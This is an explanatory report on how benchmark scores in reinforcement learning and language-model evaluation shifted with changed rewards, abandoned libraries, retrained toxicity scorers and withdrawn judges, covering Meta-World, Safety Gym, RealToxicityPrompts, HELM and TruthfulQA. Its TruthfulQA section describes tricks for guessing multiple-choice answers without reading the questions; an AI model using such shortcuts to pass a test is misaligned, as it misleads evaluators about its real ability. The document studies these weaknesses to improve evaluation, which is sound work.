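*Projected Task-Specific Layers for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an attempt to reproduce the published scores of CARE, a method that uses written descriptions of the tasks. The researchers could not match the scores, even though they used CARE's own code, the same parameters and the same version of Meta-World, and averaged over 10 or 20 seeds.

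### Meta-learning results

Meta-World also has task sets for meta-learning, in which an agent practises on some tasks and then adapts quickly to new ones. ML10 has 10 training tasks and ML45 has 45, and each has five unseen tasks for testing. McLean and colleagues tried two standard methods. MAML trains the agent to a starting point from which it can learn a new task with a little extra training. RL² gives the agent its whole history of observations, actions and rewards, so that it can adapt without further training.

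They found no statistical difference between MAML on V1, MAML on V2 and RL² on V2. Their MAML implementation estimates values with a simple linear function fitted to each new batch of experience, instead of a trained neural network. This keeps the numbers that drive learning small whatever the size of the rewards. A conclusion about MAML drawn from one set of rewards would therefore probably hold for the other. The evidence is limited, however, because overall success on the unseen tasks was modest, which makes any difference harder to detect.

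RL² did much worse on V1, where it matched the low score in the original Meta-World paper. McLean and colleagues suggest that this is because RL² receives the raw reward as an input, and that reward can be very large in V1. A researcher comparing MAML with RL² would therefore have found MAML ahead on V1 but the two tied on V2.

### Earlier warnings and the repair

Researchers who used Meta-World could have known about the reward change well before 2025. In *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021), Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues tested whether extra units that adjust a network's activity help it adapt to new tasks. Their baselines scored differently from those in the original Meta-World paper. In an appendix, they attributed the difference to the new reward function and linked to the GitHub discussion that led to it.

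Their own conclusion was unaffected, because they had trained the network both with and without the extra units on the new rewards. But their warning was in the fifth appendix of a paper on another subject, and PaCo's developers put theirs in a footnote, so someone looking up a score for Soft Modularization had no reason to read either.

McLean and colleagues included both old sets of rewards in the new release of Meta-World instead of writing a third. A researcher picks between them by setting `reward_func_version` to `v1` or `v2`. Anyone can now train a new method on the rewards that an older paper used, or change only the rewards and see whether a ranking holds. The tasks now have names such as `reach-v3`, so a paper has to report the reward version separately from the task version.

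McLean and colleagues also urge researchers to run their own baselines instead of copying published scores. Meta-World's developers had given the same advice when they announced V2. The PaCo footnote shows that this is only a partial safeguard, since PaCo's researchers ran their own baselines and still got scores that now look too low.

The new release cannot reproduce every earlier result. PCGrad's developers had reported success rates of 90 per cent on MT10 and 70 per cent on MT50. With V1 rewards, McLean and colleagues got 70.5 and 45.8 per cent. They think the original experiments probably used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available, in which case nobody can rerun them.

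## Safety Gym and the abandonment of mujoco-py

OpenAI built Safety Gym specifically to measure safety. Later developers found bugs in it, but these probably did not affect the scores OpenAI published in 2019. Those findings are hard to check now because Safety Gym depends on mujoco-py, a library that stopped receiving updates, and many later results come from a successor with different robots and physics.

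### Robots, hazards and costs

Each environment puts one of three robots in a cluttered arena. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. The robot has to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a goal. Level 1 of each task has some unsafe objects, and level 2 has many more.

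Depending on the task, the robot adds to its cost by entering a hazard (a marked circle on the ground), touching a fragile vase or a pillar, pressing the wrong button, or running into a moving object called a gremlin. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorize a safe route.

Ray and colleagues measured the final policy's reward and cost, as well as the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. They included the cost rate because a robot learning in the real world could cause harm during training. They chose the cost limit of 25 themselves, since Safety Gym does not set one. Agents that keep to the limit are compared on reward and cost rate, and one beats another if it does better on one of these measures and at least as well on the other.

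### How CPO and the Lagrangian methods work

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) changes the policy in small steps. After each batch of episodes, it estimates how a change Δ in the policy's parameters would affect reward and cost. It then looks for the change that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted cost under the limit:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c + b^\top \Delta \le d, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta$$

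Here *g* and *b* are the estimated slopes of reward and cost, *J_c* is the current average cost, and *d* is the cost limit. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one. The matrix *H* measures how much the policy's behaviour changes, and δ is the most it may change in one step. The slopes come from noisy samples and are accurate only for very small changes, so the real cost can exceed the prediction.

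Lagrangian methods treat the limit as an adjustable fine. They solve

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big)$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, *J_r* is the average reward and λ is the size of the fine. While the average cost is above 25, λ rises and unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive. Once the cost falls below 25, λ falls too. Ray and colleagues added this to PPO and to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an older algorithm that limits each policy change in the same way as CPO. The fine takes time to adjust, so the cost can swing above and below the limit during training.

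### The 2019 result

Ray and colleagues found that CPO broke the cost limit in nearly every environment, while the Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within it. The table shows this finding by robot. A violation score of 1 means the same excess cost as plain PPO, and reward is also measured relative to plain PPO.

| Robot | CPO violation | CPO reward | PPO-Lagrangian violation | PPO-Lagrangian reward | TRPO-Lagrangian violation | TRPO-Lagrangian reward |
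|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.353 | 1.005 | 0.054 | 0.348 | 0.014 | 0.565 |
| Car | 0.361 | 0.794 | 0.004 | 0.373 | 0.022 | 0.374 |
| Doggo | 1.065 | 0.552 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.054 |
| All 18 environments | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.026 | 0.240 | 0.018 | 0.331 |

With Point, CPO matched plain PPO's reward with about a third of the excess cost, a useful result even though it exceeded the limit. With Doggo, CPO had slightly more excess cost than an algorithm with no safety constraint. The Lagrangian methods kept Doggo safe but earned almost no reward, so they had not learned to do the task safely either.

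OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), called the results preliminary but said they overturned "a previous result in the field", which came from the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Joshua Achiam was the first author of that paper and also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, so a biased or careless test of CPO seems unlikely. However, the Safety Gym version of CPO left out the trained failure predictor that adjusted the cost in the 2017 version. Ray and colleagues also tuned the settings by hand, used three seeds, and warned that their results might not show any method at its best.

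### How the benchmark became hard to run

OpenAI later marked Safety Gym as archived, with "no updates expected", according to a copy of the project's description in the *Safety Gym* entry on Ecosyste.ms, a service that keeps records of open-source software.

The larger problem was mujoco-py, OpenAI's library for controlling the MuJoCo physics engine from Python. The *Safety-Gymnasium* page on PyPI, the main directory of Python packages, lists Safety Gym as dependent on mujoco-py 2.0.2.7, which dates from October 2019. MuJoCo stayed in active development and gained a new Python library, but mujoco-py received no updates or support after 2021. It needs particular compiler versions, so it can fail to install on a newer computer.

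Installation had been a problem from the start. On 25 December 2019, about a month after the release, a user reported that mujoco-py would not install. GitHub's *Issues* lists that report, which drew 12 comments, as still open, alongside a report of another failed installation from December 2021 and a question from April 2024 about whether Safety Gym works on Windows. Another user's proposed update to newer versions of Gym and mujoco-py was still open about two years after it was submitted, according to Ecosyste.ms' *openai/safety-gym issues and pull requests*.

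OpenAI archived mujoco-py in May 2026 with 427 issues still open, according to records from Ecosyste.ms. None of this changed a published score, but it made the 2019 experiments harder to repeat with the original benchmark, although at least one team did so in 2023.

### Safety-Gymnasium's fixes and new robots

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to Safety Gym that uses MuJoCo directly and installs with one command. It includes the old tasks and adds new robots and tasks, some of which limit a robot's speed. It also returns the cost as a separate value at each step, so a training program is less likely to miss it.

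An appendix to their paper lists four problems with Safety Gym. One concerns lidar, the simulated sensor that tells the robot how close objects are. The version of lidar that traces rays through the scene could not detect low-lying objects. By default, however, Safety Gym uses another version that calculates readings from the objects' positions, so the fault probably did not affect the 2019 scores.

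The second problem was that the code described every sensor reading as ranging from minus to plus infinity. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this was misleading but say it did not make the environments behave incorrectly. Safety Gym also required an old version of NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work, and this requirement could stop the program with an error.

Their remaining complaint was that the cost is always 0 or 1, so a robot that nudges a vase incurs the same cost as one that sends it flying. This is a reasonable criticism of the design, but the rule is not a defect in the sense used here, because Ray and colleagues had documented it. Changing it would also change what a limit of 25 means. If a hard collision had a cost of 3 instead of 1, for example, an agent would reach the limit after far fewer of them.

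Ji and colleagues retuned Point and Car, which had been shaking too much as they moved, and this is a bigger obstacle to comparing old and new scores. A steadier robot may steer around hazards more easily, or it may drive faster and hit more of them, so costs could change even if the learning method stayed the same. The paper doesn't report scores for the same agent on both the old and new robots, so the size of the effect is unknown.

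Safety-Gymnasium is therefore a port that changes the task somewhat. A clean re-run would have kept the robots and the learning code and replaced only mujoco-py. The developers did rename the tasks, for example from `Safexp-PointGoal1-v0` to `SafetyPointGoal1-v0`, so readers can tell which benchmark a score came from.

### Repeating the CPO comparison

The closest thing to a re-run was by Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, whose *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) used the original Safety Gym to compare a new method, CPPO, with CPO and both Lagrangian methods. They adapted OpenAI's 2019 learning code to a different software library and ran six seeds on three tasks: pushing a box with the Car robot, pushing a box with the Point robot, and reaching goals with the Point robot. The cost limit, batch size and length of training matched those of 2019, but the neural networks had two layers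 of 64 units instead of 256.

CPO again went over the limit. Xuan and colleagues report that it did so "in all four tasks", but they tested five, including two from outside Safety Gym, and it is unclear which one they left out. They had an interest in showing that CPO fails, because CPPO is meant to fix that failure. Still, their result agrees with that of a team that included CPO's inventor.

Safety-Gymnasium allows a wider comparison. Ji and colleagues released it with SafePO, a library of learning algorithms, and checked SafePO against two older libraries, OpenAI's from 2019 and the independent RL-Safety-Algorithms. They seem to have run all three on the new benchmark, since the comparison includes speed-limit tasks that Safety Gym never had. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports scores from a fourth library on some of the same tasks. The table gives the average cost per episode on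 the four navigation tasks that all four libraries share.

| Method and code | Car, Button 1 | Car, Goal 1 | Point, Button 1 | Point, Goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, OpenAI 2019 | 91 | 62 | 75 | 50 |
| CPO, RL-Safety-Algorithms | 83 | 31 | 81 | 51 |
| CPO, SafePO | 44 | 41 | 40 | 27 |
| CPO, OmniSafe | 38 | 43 | 40 | 29 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI 2019 | 20 | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, RL-Safety-Algorithms | 16 | 23 | 22 | 18 |
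| TRPO-Lagrangian, SafePO | 27 | 27 | 32 | 23 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, OmniSafe | 38 | 27 | 31 | 23 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI 2019 | 17 | 13 | 24 | 19 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO | 12 | 10 | 33 | 38 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, OmniSafe | 56 | 22 | 21 | 26 |

CPO exceeds the cost limit of 25 in all 16 of its results. With OpenAI's code, its cost is two to four times the limit, while the Lagrangian methods stay under the limit in all but one case, which exceeds it by one point. The 2019 finding therefore reappears clearly when the old learning code runs on the new robots, which suggests that the retuned robots and the new engine had little effect on it.

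The newer learning code makes a bigger difference. SafePO's version of CPO has a little over half the cost of OpenAI's version, averaged over the four tasks, but it also earns much less reward on some of them. On the Point button task, SafePO's CPO earned 12 per cent of plain PPO's reward, compared with 70 per cent for OpenAI's. SafePO's CPO may be more cautious, which would make it safer without making it a better implementation.

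The Lagrangian methods do worse in the newer libraries, where they exceed the limit in 10 of 16 results. Some of these results are only slightly over, and the scores are noisy. OmniSafe's score of 56 for PPO-Lagrangian on the Car button task has a standard deviation of 90, so a few very bad runs or episodes could account for it.

### All 18 environments in SafePO

SafePO reports scores for every combination of robot, task and level in the original benchmark. On the 12 environments with Point or Car, CPO kept its cost within the limit of 25 in two, PPO-Lagrangian in four and TRPO-Lagrangian in five. Their average costs were 34, 31 and 30, respectively. CPO is still the least safe of the three, but the gap is far smaller than in 2019, and none of them reliably stays within the limit.

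Even this order depends on how one combines the results. Applying the 2019 violation formula to SafePO's average costs gives rough scores of 0.11 for CPO, 0.18 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.22 for TRPO-Lagrangian, which puts CPO first. In 2019 their scores for the same environments were 0.36, 0.03 and 0.02. But much of the reversal comes from the two level 2 pushing tasks, in which plain PPO is only about 20 points over the limit. The formula divides by that excess, so a moderate cost produces a very large score. Without those two tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian falls to 0.03, while CPO stays at 0.11 and PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.12.

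The comparison is clearer under Ray and colleagues' rule that any safe agent beats any unsafe one. In seven of the 12 environments, at least one Lagrangian method stayed within the limit and CPO did not. The opposite happened only once, on the harder Car pushing task. In three environments all three methods exceeded the limit, so the rule does not rank them.

Doggo, the only original robot that Ji and colleagues do not report retuning, gives the most surprising result. In 2019, CPO's excess cost with Doggo was higher than plain PPO's, but in the new results CPO stayed within the cost limit in five of Doggo's six environments. In three of those five, it earned almost no reward, so the robot may have stayed safe only because it made little progress on the task. The exceptions were the easier goal and pushing tasks. On the goal task, CPO earned a reward of 12.7 at a cost of 12.4. TRPO-Lagrangian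 and PPO-Lagrangian also stayed within the limit but earned 7.9 and 2.0, while plain PPO earned 43.1. On the pushing task, CPO earned 0.41 at zero cost, compared with plain PPO's 0.90.

CPO also does well on the six speed-limit tasks, which use walking, running and swimming robots from Gym. It kept to the limit on all six in both SafePO and OmniSafe, while each Lagrangian method exceeded it on at least one in both libraries. These results fit Ray and colleagues' suggestion that CPO failed in Safety Gym because those environments were harder than the ones in the 2017 paper.

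### Verdict on the 2019 claims

Later results support the claim that CPO exceeds the cost limit for Point and Car. It did so on the original benchmark in 2023, and on the new benchmark with four implementations in every reported goal and button task. For Doggo, the only later results suggest that CPO stays within the limit, but near-zero rewards on half of the tasks make them hard to interpret.

Two claims about Lagrangian methods are weakened. The claim that they more or less reliably keep to the limit holds with the 2019 code and RL-Safety-Algorithms but not with SafePO or OmniSafe. The claim that they rank above CPO usually holds for Point and Car, though by a much smaller margin in the newer libraries, but not on the speed-limit tasks.

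Several differences between the experiments make it hard to say why the margin shrank. SafePO collects 20,000 steps before each update, while the 2019 experiments collected 30,000 for Point and Car and 60,000 for Doggo. Its networks for Point and Car have 64 units per layer instead of 256. Its penalty may also adjust at a different speed, and Ji and colleagues warn that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to such settings.

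SafePO and OmniSafe should not count as two independent checks either. Ji led both libraries, and some of their scores are nearly identical. On the Humanoid speed-limit task, for example, TRPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 59.85 in one and 59.56 in the other. RL-Safety-Algorithms is better evidence because it comes from a different developer, though Ji and colleagues ran it.

A more decisive test would run OpenAI's 2019 code and SafePO on the same robots with the same network size, batch size and number of seeds. If the gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods still depended on the library, the learning code would have to be the cause.

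### Other suites and the upkeep of Safety-Gymnasium

Two other safety suites never depended on mujoco-py. DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds, from 2017, consists of small grid environments in which the agent sees a reward while a hidden function checks whether it behaved safely. Only one of these environments was meant to measure safe exploration, as Ray and colleagues pointed out. Bullet-Safety-Gym has simulated robots like Safety Gym's but uses the free Bullet physics engine. Safety-Gymnasium's developers compare it with four other safety libraries, but not with either of these suites. The SafePO and OmniSafe tables have no results for the two suites, so they can't be used to check findings from either one.

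Safety-Gymnasium also shows signs of neglect. In the year to about September 2025, users opened nine issues and the developers merged two code changes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium*. Another Ecosyste.ms record lists the latest code change as 27 February 2025. The GitHub project listing *safe policy optimization* shows an update on 4 December 2025 but does not describe it.

The project's instructions still rule out Python 3.11, released in 2022, because of a conflict with a graphics library. Versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 of Safety-Gymnasium, which changed the camera-based tasks and some robot-hand tasks, were too large for PyPI, so users have to download them by hand. The one-command installation provides an older version, and a paper that names only "Safety-Gymnasium" does not show which version it used.

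Safety-Gymnasium also requires exactly MuJoCo 2.3.0 and Gymnasium 0.26.3. This keeps the physics the same across studies, but it excludes later fixes, including the version 5 fixes to Ant and Humanoid. Safety Gym had also required one exact version of NumPy, and that requirement later became one of the reasons the benchmark would not run.

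## Toxicity and truthfulness scores that relied on changing or withdrawn scoring models

Perspective API, which produced many published toxicity scores, runs only on Google's servers. Nobody outside Google can go back to an earlier version, whereas researchers who wanted MuJoCo's old contact forces could install the old engine. TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, came with an automatic judge that OpenAI hosted and later withdrew.

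### How RealToxicityPrompts uses Perspective

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free tool for detecting abusive comments online. It takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

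To build RealToxicityPrompts, released in 2020, Samuel Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score sentences from web pages. They picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. A prompt counts as toxic if its own Perspective score is above 0.5.

To test a language model, researchers have it continue each prompt 25 times and send the results to Perspective. They often report the expected maximum toxicity:

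$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\max_{1\le j\le 25}\, s(x_{ij})$$

Here *N* is the number of prompts and *s*(*x_ij*) is Perspective's score for the *j*th continuation of prompt *i*. The formula takes the highest toxicity score among each prompt's continuations and averages these scores over the prompts. Researchers report toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, so a change to Perspective can alter both the scores and which group a prompt belongs in.

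### The same text, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time to correct weaknesses. Users could not choose a version, and Jigsaw warned that it could not announce every update. Each unannounced update also changed the scoring in every benchmark that used the service.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured how Perspective's scores had changed by re-scoring the RealToxicityPrompts data set in February 2023. The published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 per cent by these counts, though the paper reports 49. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

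The new scores look more accurate, at least where they changed most. The opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Under the new scores, 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic, and those with the largest increases mostly contained obscene compound words that the older version had missed.

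Another problem is that researchers usually re-score a model's continuations but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts. Many prompts in the "toxic" group are harmless by the current standard, and they tend to lead to harmless continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the prompts as well, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially on toxic prompts, so the usual procedure had made the models look safer.

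### Rankings in HELM

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a public comparison to which its maintainers at Stanford add new models over time. The main measure in its test based on RealToxicityPrompts is the toxic fraction, the share of continuations that Perspective classes as toxic. The maintainers did not re-score older entries when Perspective changed.

In April 2023, about six months after HELM's release, Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored its saved continuations from all 37 models. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the toxicity ranking.

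| Model | Toxic fraction in HELM | Re-scored | Rank in HELM | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31 | 34 |
| Microsoft TNLGv2 7B | 0.096 | 0.096 | 30 | 32 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26 | 31 |

In the original table, text-davinci-002 scored as slightly less toxic than text-curie-001. Re-scoring the same outputs reversed the order, with text-curie-001 less toxic by 0.011.

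The jump of 12 places is less dramatic than it sounds, because only 0.013 separates 17th place from 32nd after re-scoring. HELM collects five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, so a toxic fraction near 0.09 has a standard error of at least 0.004, and many of these ranks were never reliable. The least toxic models barely changed rank, and Cohere's models stayed in the top ten. Pozzobon and colleagues all worked for Cohere or its research arm, but they published their code and data.

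They also noticed a problem in HELM that re-scoring does not fix. If a model gives the same toxic continuation five times, HELM counts it once but still divides by five. The model scores 0.2 on that prompt, while a model that writes five different toxic continuations scores 1. HELM's settings make identical continuations likely for some models, so repetition may be lowering their toxic fractions.

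### UDDIA and its inherited baselines

UDDIA adjusts a language model's output during generation to reduce both toxicity and bias. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022), which introduced the technique, reports "top detoxification performance". It took its results for rival methods from the 2021 paper on DExperts, which steers a model using two others, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. UDDIA's scores were therefore newer than those of its rivals.

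Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the saved text from UDDIA and the older methods together. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent within months of publication. The other methods' scores also fell, and relative to them UDDIA looked more toxic than its paper had reported, while DAPT, which trains a model further on non-toxic text, looked less toxic. This weakens the UDDIA paper's claim, because part of the method's published advantage came from the older scoring of the other methods.

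These figures also show how large a false gain could be. Suppose a researcher had re-released UDDIA under a new name in 2023, rescored the same text, and used UDDIA's published result as the baseline. The renamed method would appear to cut expected maximum toxicity by 29 per cent, from 33.2 to 23.6.

Absolute RealToxicityPrompts scores from 2020 do not hold under the later version of Perspective. HELM's finding about which models were least toxic still holds, but parts of its ranking further down do not. No one has retested most of the other papers that copied old baselines.

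### The end of Perspective

Nobody will be able to repeat this kind of check with Perspective itself after 31 December 2026, when the service will end, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026. It offers no direct help with migration and tells users only that other tools inspired by Perspective exist.

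The quota limits how much old work can be re-scored in time. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, reports a free limit of one query per second, or 86,400 a day. Evaluating one method on 10,000 prompts with 25 continuations each takes 250,000 queries, or almost three days at that rate.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, so developers of a new scorer can compare it with Perspective on those texts after the shutdown. The archive has no scores for anything a model writes later. The researchers have also asked Jigsaw to release the old model versions and the instructions it gave the people who labelled the training data.

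### TruthfulQA's judge

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Models answer in their own words. An answer counts as truthful if it states nothing false, so "No comment" qualifies, but answers are scored separately for informativeness.

Human grading is slow, so Lin and colleagues also trained an automatic grader, GPT-judge. They further trained (fine-tuned) a 6.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 6,900 reference answers they had written themselves and about 15,500 model answers labelled by humans. GPT-judge agreed with human graders on 90 to 96 per cent of answers from models left out of its training. A second fine-tuned model graded informativeness.

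The underlying model was OpenAI's Curie. In 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that Curie and other GPT-3 models would shut down on 4 January 2024. Software that requested plain Curie would switch automatically to a newer model, davinci-002, but anyone with a fine-tuned model would have to retrain it on a different base. A program that used plain Curie as a scorer could therefore have changed models without its user noticing, whereas a TruthfulQA user would have noticed when the judge stopped working.

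The shutdown did not affect the main findings of 2021, because Lin and colleagues had used human grading for all their results on written answers, including the finding that the best model was truthful on 58 per cent of questions and a person on 94 per cent. It did affect later papers that used GPT-judge alone. *LLaMA* (2023) compared Meta's LLaMA models, graded by "specially trained models via the OpenAI API", with GPT-3 scores copied from an earlier paper. LLaMA's 7-billion-parameter model was truthful on 33 per cent of questions and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 31 per cent. With 817 questions, that gap is within sampling error whichever judge is used. For answers that were both truthful and informative, the gap was 29 against 19 per cent, which a modest change of judge would probably not reverse.

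*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) offers better evidence because it checked GPT-judge against human graders. It introduced ITI, which shifts a model's internal activity to make its answers more truthful. People blindly graded answers from LLaMA with and without ITI. Compared with their grades, GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but it did not appear to favour either version. The comparison between the two versions should therefore still hold without GPT-judge, even if the exact scores do not.

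### Open replacements

AllenAI, a non-profit research institute, trained replacement judges for truthfulness and informativeness from Llama 2 7B, a model that anyone can download and keep. It warns that the judges may not work on questions outside TruthfulQA. In *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues tested this truthfulness judge and trained others to grade answers in five languages. *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes* (2024) describes a judge based on Llama 3 8B, and *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024) describes a multilingual one called MM-Judge.

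Calvo Figueras and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

*p_o* is the observed share of answers on which the graders agree, and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. In the English sample, people judged about 61 per cent of answers truthful. If the automatic judge rated the same share truthful, *p_e* would be about 0.52, and a kappa of 0.71 would mean agreement on roughly 86 per cent of answers.

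| Truthfulness judge | Agreement with people | How it was measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-judge (withdrawn) | 90–96% | Answers from models left out of training |
| AllenAI, Llama 2 7B | κ = 0.71 (about 86%) | 400 English answers from four newer models |
| Calvo Figueras and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | κ = 0.74 (about 88%) | The same 400 answers |
| *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes*, Llama 3 8B | 93% | TruthfulQA's labelled answers |
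| MM-Judge | 91.8% | Annotators checked its verdicts on one model's answers |

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the judges. Newer models write longer answers with more claims to check, which may explain why the two kappa results look lower than GPT-judge's original figures. MM-Judge's result may be too high, because the annotators assessed verdicts the judge had already given. Calvo Figueras and colleagues state that the Llama 2 judge performed about as well as the GPT-3 one, but its kappa in Basque was only 0.20. Their informativeness judges also agreed poorly with people on the answers of chat models, which were rarely uninformative.

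Other researchers use a general-purpose model to grade the answers, as *TruthFlow* (2025) did with GPT-4. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), a majority vote of model graders ranked three models in the same order as a majority vote of human graders. But the model graders gave Llama 3.1 70B a score of 48 per cent and the human graders gave it 55, so a score from one kind of grader is a poor baseline for a score from the other.

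Using a hosted model for scoring also brings back the original problem, because the provider can withdraw it. OpenAI currently plans to shut down gpt-5.1 on 1 April 2027, and fine-tuned versions of the models on its shutdown list will end with their base models.

### The multiple-choice correction

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question, which needs no judge. In January 2025, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* how to guess many of the answers without seeing the questions. Turner examined 256 questions and described two tricks. One is to rule out any answer that implies another. If "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana" are both options, neither can be the only correct one. The other is to choose the answer least like the rest.

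TurnTrout estimated that combining the tricks would give 79.6 per cent accuracy, though a labelling mistake may have made this slightly too high. A working version, in which a language model saw the answers but not the question, scored 66.6 per cent. Random guessing gives 22.4 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 60 per cent when OpenAI released it.

These tricks work only if a model sees all the options together. Lin and colleagues scored each answer separately, by how likely the model was to produce it, so the tricks could not have affected their multiple-choice results. The weakness appeared when later testers began showing models the whole list.

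TruthfulQA's developers responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer per question, matched in length and format where possible. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), Evans, Chua and Lin compared models on both versions, found very similar performance, and concluded that past results were "likely valid". They reasoned that capable models would do better on the old version if its extra options gave useful hints, but nearly all did better on the new one.

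That argument is weaker than it looks, because guessing between two options succeeds half the time. A model that knows 60 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80 per cent on the new version and about 69 on the old. The old score would be higher only if hints raised the model's success at guessing on the old version from 22 per cent to more than 50. The close match between models' scores on the two versions is better evidence. It supports the old rankings, but some absolute scores could still be inflated.

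*Judging by the Cover* reports that a simple statistical model can tell the new version's true answers from its false ones without the question, using six features such as word count and number of negations.

The withdrawal of GPT-judge did not affect TruthfulQA's 2021 human-graded findings, which never relied on it. Rankings from the multiple-choice version mostly held after that version was corrected. Nobody appears to have systematically re-graded the results in papers that relied on GPT-judge alone, so most of their claims remain untested.

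### Saved outputs and frozen scorers

Re-scoring requires the original text, so Pozzobon and colleagues could test HELM and UDDIA only because other researchers had published or shared their models' outputs. They advise treating any score without saved text as outdated. For a benchmark like HELM, they recommend re-scoring a fixed set of texts whenever maintainers add a model and, if those scores have changed, re-scoring every earlier model too.

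Publishing only the grades is less useful than publishing the answers too. Stanford AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC* preserves right-or-wrong results for 150 models on all 817 multiple-choice questions, so anyone can drop a faulty question and recalculate the ranking. But grades alone would not be enough to rescore written answers with a new judge model.

An open scoring model with fixed weights avoids unannounced changes, but it also keeps its mistakes. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's data and tends to treat profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. Llama Guard, an open model from Meta, applies a written policy that the user supplies, so two teams can get different scores from the same model. Hartmann and colleagues count this against such models, but it is easier to fix than a hidden update because a team can publish its policy along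 with the exact model version.

There are good reasons to switch to an improved scorer. Freezing the 2020 version of Perspective would have kept comparisons consistent, but it would also have kept penalizing language models for mentioning an Indonesian football club. An old scorer will also miss new slurs. An updated scorer gives a better estimate of how much toxic text a model produces now, and it compares methods fairly if researchers apply it to all their outputs. Keeping the old scorer as well would let them see how much of a change since an earlier paper comes from the model and how much from the scorer.

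## Sabre: an evaluation bug behind a claimed defence against adversarial examples

RealToxicityPrompts and TruthfulQA give every model the same fixed inputs. To test whether a system can withstand an attack, the tester instead has to search for inputs that make that particular system fail. If a bug weakens the search, the tester finds fewer failures and the system looks safer than it is. This happened with Sabre, a defence for machine-learning classifiers accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

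### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model go wrong. Nicholas Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, gives the example of a stop sign that looks normal to people but that a self-driving car mistakes for a speed limit sign. Carlini is a security researcher who has broken more than 30 published defences, including Sabre.

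Researchers usually limit how far the attacker may change each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the usual limit for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, is 0.3. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it is 8/255, or about 0.03, a change that people can hardly see. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit:

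$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

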